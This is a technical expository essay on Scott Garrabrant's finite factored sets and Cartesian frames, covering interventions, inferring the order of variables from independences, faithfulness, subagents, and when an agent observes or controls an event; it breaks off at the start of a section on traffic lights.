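Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on causal graphs are highly successful at modeling independence, interventions and counterfactuals. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes graphs, their equations and d-separation as the foundation of modern causal inference. Independence is also quick to compute on a graph, since the algorithm in *d-Separation* finds every node independent of a given set in time proportional to the number of arrows. The slides for the MIRI talk list efficient inference with factored sets only as future work.

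The most important gap is interventions, which change a system from outside, as when someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it. The standard way to model an intervention in a causal graph is to replace a variable's equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations unchanged. The main text of the 2024 paper on factored spaces defines no such operation.

Mooij's main example, a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, shows what would be needed. When the water level has settled, three equations hold (in suitable units):

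- outflow equals inflow, I;
- outflow equals the drain's area, K, times the square root of the pressure at the drain;
- pressure equals gravity, g, times the water's depth.

If inflow, drain area and gravity each have finitely many possible values that combine freely, they are the factors of a factored set. The history of the outflow is {I}, that of the pressure is {I, K}, and that of the depth is {I, K, g}. The outflow is therefore strictly before the pressure, which is strictly before the depth. Mooij obtains the same order from his graph using a method that Herbert Simon published in 1953.

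Some interventions are easy to describe in this factored set. Moving the bathtub to Mars changes only g, which isn't in the histories of outflow or pressure, so both stay the same. Setting the depth to a fixed value d is harder to describe. Mooij finds three physical ways to do it, and their effects differ.

| Procedure | Outflow | Pressure | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| leave the bathtub alone | I | I² / K² | I² / (K²g) |
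| cut the sides down to height d so that it overflows | K√(gd) | gd | d |
| disable the drain and reroute the inflow to the outflow at height d | I | gd | d |
| seal the full bathtub at height d | I | I² / K² | d |

Each procedure replaces a different one of the three equations, so "set the depth to d" is ambiguous. An ordinary causal graph can't resolve the ambiguity because it assigns exactly one equation to each variable. Mooij resolves it by naming the equation as well as the variable. Overflowing also reverses the order, because the outflow then depends on g and K, while the pressure depends only on g.

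A factored set contains only the solution to the equations, not the equations themselves. That solution is one row of the table, and nothing in the first row determines the other three. A modeler could add a factor that records which procedure is used and put all four rows into one factored set. Mooij similarly adds a variable that distinguishes an observed system from an altered one, then uses B-separation to find what stays the same. But the modeler has to know the equations to fill in the rows, so the causal knowledge comes from outside the factored set.

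Mooij's work also weakens an argument for replacing graphs. In 2024, Garrabrant and colleagues could object that existing causal models with deterministic constraints had no rule for independence comparable to d-separation. Mooij provides such a rule, and a calculus of interventions, for a broad class of systems of equations, including systems with loops. *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) also allows loops and represents a deterministic link by leaving out the random error. These methods still start from a chosen list of variables.

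### Do graphs need replacing?

In the discussion under MIRI's transcript of the talk, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that a causal graph with N nodes can be seen as a model with 2N variables, because each node has its own noise variable and is a function of that noise and its parents. Factored sets keep the independent noise variables but allow the observations to be any functions of them. Christiano saw this as replacing Pearl's graph with a bipartite one, in which arrows run from noise to observations, and allowing deterministic arrows. He thought the talk's emphasis on sets rather than variables was mostly a distraction.

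Garrabrant replied that the bipartite graph seems natural only to someone who starts from Pearl, and that graphs stop being useful once one works directly with factored sets. He suggested that the disagreement might come from his interest in uses other than inferring time from statistics. Christiano agreed about the starting point. Much of this dispute is about presentation, but the bipartite graph does leave out some information. It shows which factors each variable depends on, and the example with the noisy copy of coin B showed that this isn't always enough to determine which variables are independent once others are known.

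Koen Holtman, another reader, thought the name "finite factored sets" draws attention to how a modeler divides the world into variables. Different divisions can lead to very different causal graphs, and he noted that the usual accounts of Pearl's method don't emphasize this step. He left open whether the name should stress it, since Garrabrant also spends a lot of time on an equivalent of the graph's arrows. A later reviewer of the talk said they still thought mostly in causal diagrams after a year or two with factored sets, partly because they disliked combinatorics.

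A deeper disagreement is about what a variable is. In the story of Alice and the envelopes, Christiano observed that if Alice reads perfectly in every possible world, nobody can change what she perceives without changing what the envelopes contain. People can still imagine changing only her perception, and he thought this was why it seems wrong to place her knowledge before Bob's. Garrabrant broadly agreed with this explanation, which follows from his view that variables carrying the same information are the same variable. Pearl treats a perfect copy of a variable as a separate node that an intervention can set on its own.

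The reader who had proposed the envelopes then extended the example. Alice tells Bob what is in three envelopes but keeps the contents of a fourth to herself, and Bob opens seven others. Her knowledge isn't before his, because his doesn't depend on the fourth envelope. If she later forgets what was in the fourth envelope, her knowledge becomes strictly before his. Garrabrant accepted that the order disagrees with physical time here. He explained that what Alice knows after forgetting is a new, coarser variable, which can have a different place in the order.

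The same reader asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that X is before Y. "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign," Garrabrant wrote, before offering several. One was that anything useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X. He also predicted that if X and Y both appear in a causal graph that fits the data and has no deterministic links or coincidental independences, then a path of arrows runs from X to Y. On that answer, a scientist can keep using causal graphs and use factored sets to narrow down which ones are possible.

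## Can the order of variables be inferred from probabilities alone?

Suppose someone records two bits many times and finds that 56% of the pairs are 00, 14% are 01, 6% are 10 and 24% are 11. Let X again be the first bit, Y the second, and V whether they match. X and Y are dependent, because Y is 0 in 80% of the cases where X is 0 and in only 20% of the cases where X is 1.

A causal graph method given only X and Y can't determine the direction of the arrow between them, because an arrow from X to Y, an arrow from Y to X and a hidden common cause can all produce exactly these percentages. In the MIRI talk, Garrabrant argued that working from a fixed list of variables had kept people from asking the obvious next question, whether X is independent of V. X is independent of V in these data because the bits match 80% of the time whether X is 0 or 1. Garrabrant's method infers from this that X is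 strictly before Y.

### Models with hidden structure

Different factorizations of the same four worlds give different orders, so inferring an order from data requires ruling out factored sets that don't fit the data.

Let Ω be the set of outcomes that an observer can tell apart, which here are the four strings. Garrabrant looks for a factored set model of Ω, which consists of a factored set and a function that assigns an outcome to each of its worlds. Several worlds can have the same outcome, as in the drug trial, which had eight worlds but only four observable combinations of treatment and recovery. Factoring Ω itself would be too restrictive, because two situations can differ without looking different. Since every world has an outcome, any question about outcomes is also a question about worlds, so X, Y and V have histories in every model.

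Garrabrant represents the data as an "orthogonality database" ("orthogonality" is his 2021 term for structural independence). It contains one list of pairs of variables that must be structurally independent, possibly given a third variable, and another list of pairs that must not be. A model fits the database if it satisfies both lists, and the database implies that X is before Y only if X is before Y in every model that fits.

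Adding a requirement can only remove models, so any conclusion that follows from a few requirements still follows when more are added. A proof can therefore use just the facts it needs. But if the requirements contradict each other, no model fits, and every possible order follows trivially. This is why Garrabrant begins each example by finding at least one model that fits.

### The proof for two bits

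The two-bit example requires only that X and V be structurally independent and that V not be structurally independent of itself. Only a constant is structurally independent of itself, so the second requirement means that V takes both of its values. Without it, a model could assign the outcome 00 to every world, and then all three variables would be constants with empty histories.

The factored set with X and V as its factors fits both requirements. In every other model that fits, the order follows in four steps:

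1. Y and V together determine X, so H(X) ⊆ H(Y) ∪ H(V).
2. H(X) shares no factors with H(V), so all of H(X) must lie in H(Y). X is therefore before Y.
3. X and Y together determine V, so by the same argument all of H(V) lies in H(Y).
4. V isn't a constant, so H(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X), so X is strictly before Y.

(The 2021 paper prints an intersection, H(Y) ∩ H(V), where the first step needs a union. Taken literally, the misprint would make H(X) empty and X a constant.)

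The proof has to be this general because infinitely many models fit. A modeler can always add hidden details that don't affect the outcomes. Among the four factorizations of Ω itself, only the one with factors X and V fits, because X and V share a factor in each of the others.

### A third bit

Garrabrant's second example adds a third bit, Z, and uses conditional independence. Its database has these requirements:

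- X and V are independent.
- X and Z are independent given Y, and so are V and Z.
- X and Z are dependent, and so are V and Z.
- Y doesn't completely determine Z.

The conclusion is that X is strictly before Y, which is strictly before Z.

To show that the requirements are consistent, Garrabrant builds a model with 12 worlds, the eight strings of three bits and the four strings of two bits. Its three factors are the first bit, whether the first two bits match, and whether the third bit is 0, 1 or missing, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. When the third bit is missing, the function from worlds to outcomes repeats the second bit, so the observer always sees three bits. For example, the world 01 has the outcome 011. Z is therefore sometimes a copy of Y and sometimes a random bit independent of Y.

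A reader of the version MIRI researchers posted online proposed a model with only eight worlds. Its factors are X, V and whether the second and third bits match. Once two of its histories are corrected, this model also fits the database, so the example doesn't strictly need hidden worlds. However, the 12-world model can represent more distributions, because it allows the probability that Z differs from Y to depend on whether Y is 0 or 1. In the eight-world model, that probability must be the same in both cases.

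The proof that X is strictly before Y works as it did for two bits. It also shows that H(Y) is the union of H(X) and H(V), since X and V together determine Y.

The step from Y to Z relies on the fact that X and V determine each other once Y has a known value. Garrabrant shows that, given that value, the history of any variable must then contain either all of the factors in H(Y) or none of them. The history of X contains all of them. Since Z is independent of X given Y, the history of Z contains none, so changing factors in H(Y) can't change Z as long as Y stays the same.

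But X and Z are dependent when Y is unknown, so they share some factor, and there is a world in which changing that factor alone changes Z. The change must also alter Y, because otherwise Z would have stayed the same. If all the factors outside H(Y) stay as they are in that world, Z has one value when Y is 0 and the other when Y is 1, so anything that flips Y also flips Z. Each factor in H(Y) can flip Y in some circumstances, so it also belongs to H(Z). Z has at least one factor that Y lacks, because Y doesn't completely determine Z.

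With two bits, a graph method could do the same if someone gave it V as an extra variable. X and V are independent of each other but both are related to Y, so the method would make Y a collider, with arrows from X and V.

The method fails with three bits. A standard search removes the link between two variables whenever it finds other variables that make them independent. Knowing Y makes Z independent of X and of V, so the search removes the links from Z to X and V. The thermometer problem recurs here because Y is a function of X and V. Knowing X and V fixes Y, which makes Y and Z independent, so the search also removes the link between Y and Z. Z ends up with no links, although it depends on each of the other three variables.

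### Does "before" mean "causes"?

Lee and Spekkens (2015), in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, study what can be inferred about the causes of two binary variables from their joint probabilities. They begin with earlier work on additive noise, in which the effect copies the cause except when independent noise flips it. Each direction of influence then implies a different equation between the four joint probabilities, and a third equation holds if the variables are unconnected. In a factored set, each equation means that a particular pair of variables is independent.

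| Equation | Left side | Right side | Causal model | Independent pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(00) × P(10) = P(01) × P(11) | 0.0336 | 0.0336 | Y is a noisy copy of X | X and V |
| P(00) × P(01) = P(10) × P(11) | 0.0784 | 0.0144 | X is a noisy copy of Y | Y and V |
| P(00) × P(11) = P(01) × P(10) | 0.1344 | 0.0084 | X and Y are unconnected | X and Y |

Only the first equation holds for the example, so if the noise is additive, X is the cause and Y the effect, which agrees with Garrabrant's order. A reader of the MIRI talk noticed a similar method for continuous variables. If someone fits Y as a multiple of X and the remaining error is independent of X, Y is probably downstream of X.

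But additive noise is a strong assumption, and without it an arrow from Y to X explains the same data. Suppose Y is 0 with probability 62%, and X is 0 about 90% of the time when Y is 0 and about 37% of the time when Y is 1. These numbers also give 56%, 14%, 6% and 24%. If the bits arise this way, X depends on Y, and X is independent of V only because the three probabilities happen to have the right values. The factored set for this graph doesn't fit Garrabrant's database, in which X and V must be independent whatever the probabilities are. His method therefore rules out the reversed arrow by assuming that the independence is not a coincidence.

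Even with that assumption, the inferred order doesn't show that X causes Y. Lee and Spekkens prove that any model in which one of two observed variables directly influences the other has the same observable probabilities as some model with only hidden common causes. In the example, one hidden bit could set X and influence Y, with a second hidden bit adding the noise. Forcing X to be 1 would then leave Y unchanged, whereas if X influenced Y directly, Y would usually become 1 as well. In both models, X's history is one factor and Y's history is that factor plus another, so X is strictly before Y. A scientist therefore can't use the order to determine which bit to change in order to control the other.

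### Accidental independence

Suppose X is still 0 in 70% of cases, but the bits now match exactly half the time. The four probabilities become 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%. X is still independent of V, but it is now also independent of Y, which is 0 half the time whatever X is. Since X is independent of V, X is strictly before Y. Since X is also independent of Y, the same proof with Y and V exchanged shows that X is strictly before V.

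No model can satisfy both requirements while X varies. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in H(X) must belong to H(Y) or H(V). But H(X) shares no factors with either, so it must be empty, which would make X a constant. As in the earlier example of the message and key, the composition axiom fails because X is independent of Y and of V separately but not of the two together.

Such coincidences can also arise without fair coins. A reader of the talk suggested letting X be whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether they are older than the median. Half of all people are above each median by definition, which guarantees that X is independent of V, whether the two answers match. By the two-bit proof, height would therefore come strictly before age. But Y is independent of V for the same reason, so age could equally well come strictly before height. A database that includes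 both independences is inconsistent unless V is constant.

The most extreme case has four equally likely outcomes, as with two independent fair coins. Any two of X, Y and V are then independent, so any of the three pairs could serve as the factors. No factored set can make all three pairs structurally independent, because the two variables chosen as factors jointly determine the third. A graph method given only the two coins avoids this problem and draws no arrow between them.

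Another reader compared the problem to choosing eigenvectors, the directions that a linear transformation stretches without turning. If two independent directions stretch by the same amount, so does every direction in the plane they span, and no single pair is correct. Garrabrant expects the four-outcome distribution to be common among probabilities for logical statements, which is an obstacle to applying the method to them.

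Causal discovery with graphs depends on a similar assumption, called faithfulness. This assumption fails if, for instance, a drug raises blood pressure through one mechanism and lowers it by exactly the same amount through another. The drug then looks unrelated to blood pressure even though it affects it through both mechanisms.

The usual defense of such assumptions is that exact coincidences are rare. Garrabrant and colleagues support this defense for factored sets by proving that if two variables are independent for all distributions in even a tiny region of the distributions that fit a factored set, they are structurally independent. Independence is a polynomial equation in the probabilities of the factors, and a polynomial that is zero throughout such a region is zero everywhere. An arbitrarily small change to the probabilities can therefore always break an accidental independence.

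This argument assumes that nothing pushes probabilities toward special values, but medians and fair coins do. Factored sets are also more exposed to coincidences than graphs are, because they involve every partition of the outcomes, not just a list of variables. The pair of fair coins satisfies faithfulness for a graph with two nodes, but not once V also counts as a variable.

In practice, a finite sample can't show that an independence is exact. If X is 0 in 70% of cases and the bits match 51% of the time, X and Y are slightly dependent, but even with 12,000 observations their dependence is only about two standard errors from zero. With fewer observations, an investigator could easily add the false requirement that X and Y be independent, and might then place X before V or find that no model fits.

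The reader who suggested the medians asked which real situations are free of such coincidences. Garrabrant replied by pointing again to Pearl's reliance on a given list of variables. In a study of smoking, tar and cancer, he said, someone could replace the amounts of tar and cancer with the total amount of "bad stuff" in the body and the ratio of tar to cancer. The new variables carry the same information, but applying Pearl's method to them would lead to different conclusions.

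### Grue and bleen

Garrabrant thinks the method can also help identify natural concepts. He imagines a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with the digit and the color chosen independently. Someone could describe it with two invented words from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. "Bleen" means either blue and 0 or green and 1, while "grue" means either green and 0 or blue and 1. "Blue" seems more natural than "bleen", but a person who grew up with the invented words could define "blue" as either bleen and 0 or grue and 1, which is just as complicated as our definition of "bleen".

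Suppose that 70% of the symbols are blue and 80% are 0. This is the two-bit example with color as X, the digit as V, and whether the symbol is bleen or grue as Y. Color is independent of the digit, but bleenness isn't, because about 90% of bleen symbols are 0, compared with 63% of grue ones. The method therefore places color and digit strictly before bleenness, which makes color the more basic concept even though the definitions are symmetric.

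If exactly half the symbols are blue, bleenness is just as independent of the digit as color is, so a person who starts with bleenness and the digit has an equally good claim to have found the basic concepts.

Goodman's own puzzle also remains unsolved. In his version, "grue" applies to things examined before a certain future date and found green, and to all other things if they are blue. Whether a thing is examined before that date corresponds to the digit. Everything examined so far was examined before the date, so the digit has had only one value in all the data. The proof requires a digit that varies, so it gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue" before the date arrives.

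Garrabrant claims only that being primitive is part of what makes a concept good. Temperature, for example, is far more useful than the energy of any single particle in a gas. Yet if the particles' energies are the factors, temperature is as derived as a variable can be, because it depends on all of them.

### From proofs to algorithms

In 2021, Garrabrant didn't know whether the inference problem is decidable, that is, whether some algorithm can always determine if a given order follows from a given database. One approach would be to check every model up to a size limit that depends on the number of outcomes. This would work only if larger models had no new combinations of orders, and he had no limit for which he could show this.

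Without a limit, searching through models can only refute an order, by finding a model that fits the data but lacks that order. To confirm an order, he suggested searching for proofs like those in the two examples. Together, the two searches would settle every question only if every correct conclusion had such a proof, which he doesn't claim. He also didn't know whether the search for proofs could be made efficient.

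The number of cases to check grows very quickly. With three bits there are eight outcomes and 4,140 partitions, so a complete database lists about 71 billion ordered triples of partitions as independent or dependent. A single factored set with 12 worlds has about 69 billion possible functions to the eight outcomes. A practical algorithm could check only a small fraction of these triples and functions. It would also have to tolerate errors, since billions of statistical tests are bound to produce some false independences, and a few of those can make the database inconsistent.

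The main text of the 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues doesn't answer these questions. It gives no algorithm for finding a model from data and reports no experiment. Image recognition is one of the paper's motivating problems, but even black-and-white images of three by three pixels have 512 possibilities, and the partitions of that set are far too numerous to list.

Garrabrant also suggested letting some worlds in a model have no outcome, to represent data that have passed through a filter, such as hospital records that omit people who never sought treatment. More models would then fit the same database, so fewer conclusions would follow.

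He also suggests working with the probabilities directly, without first reducing them to a list of independences. A model with n two-valued factors has only n adjustable probabilities, while a distribution over m outcomes has m − 1. If n is smaller than m − 1, the model can produce only a small subset of the possible distributions. An observed distribution in that subset is therefore evidence for the model, even if no interesting variables are independent.

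Lee and Spekkens show in detail how to test a model in this way. They write the observed probabilities as polynomials in the probabilities of the hidden variables, then eliminate the hidden ones algebraically. For example, suppose there are two independent hidden coins, and one observed bit is 1 when both coins show 1, while the other is 1 when at least one does. If both coins show 0 in a fraction a of cases and both show 1 in a fraction b, the test requires that (1 + a − b)² ≥ 4a and that the first bit is never 1 when the second is 0. When a and b are both 0.4, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1.6, so no two independent coins can produce those data, whatever their biases. The test uses more of the information in the probabilities than a list of independences would.

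They used this approach to catalogue every kind of model for two observed bits with up to four hidden bits. Many models with five hidden bits produced nothing new, which suggests the catalogue is complete, but they have not proved this. Garrabrant and colleagues cite this work as a method of causal discovery that uses independence between functions of variables, but point out that it covers only two binary variables.

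Lee and Spekkens doubt that their procedure would be practical for many more variables, because the memory needed for its algebra can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. They also treat the probabilities as exactly known in their tests. For real samples, they recommend comparing how well each causal model fits the data.

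## How do Cartesian frames separate an agent from its environment?

Cartesian frames, which Garrabrant developed the year before factored sets, begin by distinguishing an agent from its environment, whereas a factored set does not mark any of its factors as an agent. A Cartesian frame is a table whose rows are the agent's options and whose columns are the possible states of its environment. Each cell contains the world that results from that option and that state. In *Cartesian Frames*, the slides for a talk on the subject, Garrabrant (2020) lists Hutter's model of agents, Pearl's work on causality, and game theory as influences.

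A frame over a set of worlds W consists of a set of options A, a set of environment states E, and a function from A × E to W. Mathematicians already studied such structures as "Chu spaces". *Cartesian Frames* (2021) starts from the assumption that an agent can freely choose among its options, and works out how sets of options combine and how they change with the level of description. Garrabrant (2021) credits Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild with rewriting his original posts into this paper for philosophers.

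### Control and observation

Garrabrant's main example is an agent that may carry an umbrella. If it can see the weather before deciding, it has four options.

| Option | Rain | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| carry only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

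An agent that has to decide without seeing the weather has only the options "always carry" and "never carry". We can call this agent blind and the one that sees the weather sighted.

Four definitions describe what an agent can do about an event, which is any set of worlds:

- It can ensure the event if every world in some row belongs to the event.
- It can prevent the event if no world in some row belongs to it.
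- It can control the event if it can both ensure it and prevent it.
- It can observe the event if, for any two options a and b, it also has an option that gives the same world as a whenever the event happens and the same world as b whenever it doesn't.

The blind agent controls whether it carries an umbrella and observes only events that are certain or impossible. The sighted agent controls this too, as well as whether its umbrella matches the weather. It observes the rain because, for any two rows of the table, some row has the same entry as the first in rain and the same entry as the second in sun.

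No agent can both control and observe the same event, as long as the table has at least one column. Suppose an agent could both control and observe whether it carries an umbrella. It would then have the option "if I carry an umbrella, do what 'never carry' does, and otherwise do what 'always carry' does". Under this option, it would carry an umbrella exactly when it doesn't. The same contradiction arises whenever an event happens in some of a column's worlds but not in others, so an observable event must happen in all of a column's worlds or in none of them. A controllable event happens in some but not all of the worlds in every column, so it can't be observable.

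Uniform columns aren't enough for observation. The blind agent has no influence on the weather, but it can't observe the rain either, because it lacks the conditional options.

These definitions depart from ordinary speech in some extreme cases. An agent whose only option is "always carry" counts as observing everything, since it can trivially follow any rule for switching between its options. If it gains the option "never carry", it stops observing the rain. When a frame has a single column and a row for each world, the agent controls everything that isn't already settled, yet observes nothing of interest. To "observe" a fact is to be able to make one's choice depend on it, which is different from having information about it.

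Garrabrant also adds a column to the sighted agent's table for a meteor that destroys the earth before the agent is born. The agent now controls nothing. It can't ensure that it carries an umbrella, because the meteor might strike. It can ensure the event "I carry an umbrella or the meteor strikes", but it can't prevent it. By the definition, the agent also observes whether the meteor strikes, because all its options lead to the same result if it does, even though the agent never exists in that world.

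### When two frames are the same

Suppose the umbrella agent can also sing while carrying its umbrella, but the worlds differ only in umbrellas and weather. Then "always carry and sing" adds a row identical to "always carry". Garrabrant treats two frames as equivalent if deleting duplicate rows and columns and renaming the rest makes their tables the same. The agent can ensure, prevent and control the same events in equivalent frames.

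The formal definition uses morphisms, which let one agent stand in for another. A morphism from a frame with options A and states E to a frame with options B and states F consists of a function g from A to B and a function h from F back to E. For every a in A and f in F, option g(a) in state f must give the same world as option a in state h(f). One morphism from the blind agent's frame to the sighted agent's sends each option to the one with the same name. There is none in the other direction, because "carry only in rain" has no counterpart. Two frames are equivalent if there are morphisms in both directions and composing them never changes the resulting world.

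Whether two rows are duplicates depends on how much detail the worlds contain. If the worlds record only the weather, the blind agent's two rows become identical and collapse into one, so the agent observes the rain. If the worlds record only the umbrella, the agent's two columns collapse into one, and it controls everything. A coarser description can therefore change what an agent observes even though the agent stays the same.

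### Agents within agents

Cartesian frames can describe both a football player and the player's team as agents, whereas game theory usually divides the world into players that don't overlap. Frames also distinguish two ways one agent can be a subagent of another.

If an agent has options Y and faces states Z, an additive subagent has a subset of Y and faces the same states. For example, if the blind agent promises to carry an umbrella, the agent that keeps the promise has only the row "always carry".

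A multiplicative subagent makes only part of each choice. Rohin Shah, who summarized the framework for the Alignment Newsletter, gives the example of Alice and Bob, either of whom can press a button. The worlds record only whether someone presses it. As a team, they control the button. In Alice's frame, Bob belongs to the environment:

| Alice's option | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
| --- | --- | --- |
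| press | pressed | pressed |
| don't press | pressed | not pressed |

Alice can ensure that the button gets pressed but can't prevent it, so she doesn't control whether it gets pressed. In general, if X, Y and Z can vary freely and together determine the world, the team chooses X and Y and its environment is Z, while the subagent chooses only X and its environment is Y and Z. Garrabrant calls the step from the team's frame to the subagent's "externalizing" because it moves some of the agent's choices into the environment.

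Bob's frame is identical to Alice's, and nobody can reconstruct the team from the two frames alone, because the environment in each frame can press the button and might include a third person. If the worlds are detailed enough to specify who presses the button, the two frames determine the team's frame.

Garrabrant proves that every subagent arises by combining the additive and multiplicative subagent relations. For example, suppose some children are deciding whether to play baseball or football against another group. Once they commit to baseball, the committed group is an additive subagent of the undecided group. Alice, a member of the baseball team, is a multiplicative subagent of the committed group, and therefore a subagent of the undecided group.

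### The boundary as a choice of description

The four umbrella worlds support many other frames. Swapping the rows and columns makes the weather the agent, and the result is also a valid frame. A bystander's frame has one row and four columns, while a frame that combines the blind agent and the weather into one agent has four rows and one column. These frames all have the same worlds and differ only in how they divide the agent from the environment.

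Newcomb's problem shows that this choice can matter. Let each world record whether the agent takes one box or two and whether the closed box is full or empty. A frame with the columns "full" and "empty" gives the agent control over how many boxes it takes but not over what is in them. If the predictor is perfect, another frame can have a single column, in which taking one box leads to a full box and taking both leads to an empty one, so the agent also controls the contents. The frames differ in what stays fixed while the agent chooses, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

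The theory also doesn't provide a way to identify which parts of the world are agents. Shah illustrated this by treating the atmosphere as an agent that "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is hot if both happen, cool if neither does, and neutral otherwise. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral and prevent it from being hot, although it controls nothing. Shah chose the example because treating the atmosphere as an agent is unnatural. He warned readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

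Another reader pointed out that, at the smallest scale, physical laws don't send two different states to the same later state. If every pair of an option and an environment state gives a different world, the frame merely records the two choices, so interesting frames seem to need coarser worlds. But a coarse description is usually tailored to a particular agent, and the reader asked why several frames should share the same one. Part of the answer is that comparing a subagent with a larger agent, such as Alice with her team, requires a description that suits both.

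### Time in a frame

Frames have no built-in order of events. To describe a process, Garrabrant lets each option be a complete policy and each world a complete history. In his example, two players choose a three-digit binary number together. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third.

Yosef's frame has eight rows, because he has two choices for the first digit and four rules for the third: always 0, always 1, copy Zoe's digit, or reverse it. Zoe has four columns, in which she picks 0, picks 1, copies Yosef's first digit, or reverses it. Yosef can't observe Zoe's digit in this frame, because it can depend on his first choice. For example, both values of her digit appear in the column where she copies him.

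Yosef can, however, take Zoe's digit into account when he picks the third. To express this, Garrabrant externalizes the first digit. After removing duplicates, the new frame has four columns, one for each combination of the first two digits, and sixteen rows, one for each rule that sets the third digit from those two. Zoe's digit is now observable. Yosef has more rows even though he gave up a choice, because his rule must now cover both values of the first digit. Before, he chose that digit himself, so he only needed a rule for the value he chose.

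For longer processes, Garrabrant uses a sequence of partitions of the worlds. Each partition groups worlds whose histories agree up to some moment, so later partitions are finer. Externalizing them one after another gives a series of frames, each a multiplicative subagent of the one before. He proves that the agent never gains control or loses observations from one frame to the next. He interprets this as an agent moving through time and giving up control over the world in exchange for the ability to respond to it.

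This theorem holds for any sequence of increasingly fine partitions, including one that reverses the order of time. A modeler could externalize the third digit, then the second and third, and then all three. Control would still never grow and observation would still never shrink, so the theorem doesn't determine which order is correct, and the modeler has to get the order from outside the frame.

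Garrabrant later wrote that Cartesian frames mostly fail to capture a meaningful notion of time. In an interview with AXRP, he said he had wanted to derive time from something simpler, but that Cartesian frames still required too many assumptions. Every pair of an option and a state must determine a world, and the option and the state must be able to vary independently. He wanted to explain that independence instead of assuming it, which led him to structural independence and then to factored sets.

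### Translating frames into factored sets

Every frame with at least two rows and two columns can be turned into a factored set model with two factors. The cells of the table become the worlds of the factored set, the row and the column become its factors, and the entry in each cell becomes the observable outcome. The model contains everything in the frame except which factor is the agent. The sighted agent's table has eight cells and four outcomes, and each outcome comes from two cells.

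Let A be the factor for the agent's option and E the factor for the environment's state. For the sighted agent, the history of the weather is {E}. Whether this agent carries an umbrella depends on both its policy and the weather, so the history of carrying is {A, E}. The weather is therefore strictly before carrying. For the blind agent, the history of carrying is {A}, and neither variable is before the other.

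Garrabrant proved that agents can't control what they observe, and took this as a hint that observed facts come before controlled ones. The translation allows a short proof that they do. Suppose an agent observes an event R, which happens in some columns but not in others, and controls an event T.

1. Each column is either entirely inside R or entirely outside it, so R depends only on the column. Its history is {E}.
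2. Some row a ensures T and some row b prevents it, so changing the row can change whether T happens. The history of T therefore contains A.
3. Because the agent observes R, it has a row that copies a when R happens and b otherwise. In that row, T happens in some columns and not in others, so the history of T also contains E.

R is therefore strictly before T.

But two factors are too few to order the digits in Yosef and Zoe's game. If each player's complete plan is one factor, the second and third digits have the same history, so neither is strictly before the other. Splitting Yosef's plan into two factors, his first digit and his rule for choosing the third, gives the expected order.

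| Digit | History with two factors | History with three factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| first | {Yosef's plan} | {Yosef's first digit} |
| second | {Yosef's plan, Zoe's plan} | {Yosef's first digit, Zoe's plan} |
| third | {Yosef's plan, Zoe's plan} | {Yosef's first digit, Zoe's plan, Yosef's later rule} |

Yosef after his first move is a multiplicative subagent of Yosef at the start, and the three factors are the X, Y and Z from the definition of such subagents. X represents the subagent, X and Y together represent the larger agent, and Z represents the larger agent's environment. Any multiplicative subagent gives a three-factor model like this, as long as each factor can vary. The modeler still has to decide where to split the plan, but the factors then determine the order without a separate sequence of partitions.

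### What the translation loses

Swapping a frame's rows and columns doesn't change the factored set it gives. A modeler who has only the factored set therefore has to choose which factor or group of factors represents the agent before asking what the agent can ensure or prevent. Frames also have operations for committing an agent to some of its options, combining agents into teams and comparing agents through morphisms. A modeler can rebuild much of this with factors, but has to specify the agent each time.

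Frames describe what an agent could do, but they lack the probabilities for the columns and preferences among the worlds that a theory of decisions needs. Garrabrant thought both could be added later. He was more worried about logical uncertainty, the uncertainty of an agent that hasn't worked out all the consequences of what it knows. A frame assumes a complete set of possible worlds, but such an agent may not be able to tell which worlds are possible. He called connecting frames with logical uncertainty a major open problem.

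Shah welcomed the framework as a precise way to compare different boundaries between an agent and its environment. He judged foundational theories by whether someone could explain their main results without difficult notation. Most of the framework's ideas met that standard, but he found the general definition of a subagent so unintuitive that he left it out of his summary. During MIRI's talk on factored sets, Ramana Kumar mentioned that he had formalized Cartesian frames in HOL, a logic used for computer-checked proofs.

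*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends the table to many agents by giving each agent its own dimension, so three agents and an environment need a four-dimensional table. Each agent has its own list of events that it can ensure, prevent or control. The paper also defines a weaker power, "manageability", which an agent has if it can ensure an event provided that the others behave in particular ways with a given level of certainty. The paper's formula for ensuring an event combines one agent's action with the environment alone, so it works only if the environment includes the actions of all the other agents. Each agent then has an ordinary two-dimensional frame again, like Alice's with Bob in the columns.

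## When can an agent inside the world observe a fact or consider an alternative?

A driver who sees a red light decides what to do on the assumption that the light is red. Garrabrant uses factored sets to define when an assumption like this is safe. His definition involves a variable A whose values are the agent's options, an event E, and a variable W that records everything the agent cares about. A observes E with respect to W if:

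- A is structurally independent of whether E happens;
- given that E doesn't happen, A is structurally independent of W.

Roughly, the agent's choice doesn't affect whether E happens, and if E doesn't happen, the choice doesn't affect anything the agent cares about. The agent can then ignore all the worlds in which E doesn't happen. The expected value of an option a is

P(E | a) × (value of a if E happens) + P(not E | a) × (value of a if E doesn't happen).

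Both probabilities are the same for every option, and so is the value if E doesn't happen. Options can differ only in their value if E happens, so an agent that assumes E will rank them correctly. Because the independence is structural, this works whatever the probabilities of the factors are, as long as E has some chance of happening.

Garrabrant points out that "A observes E" means the agent can safely make this choice as if E were true. It doesn't imply that E is true.

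### A traffic light, a transparent box and a coin

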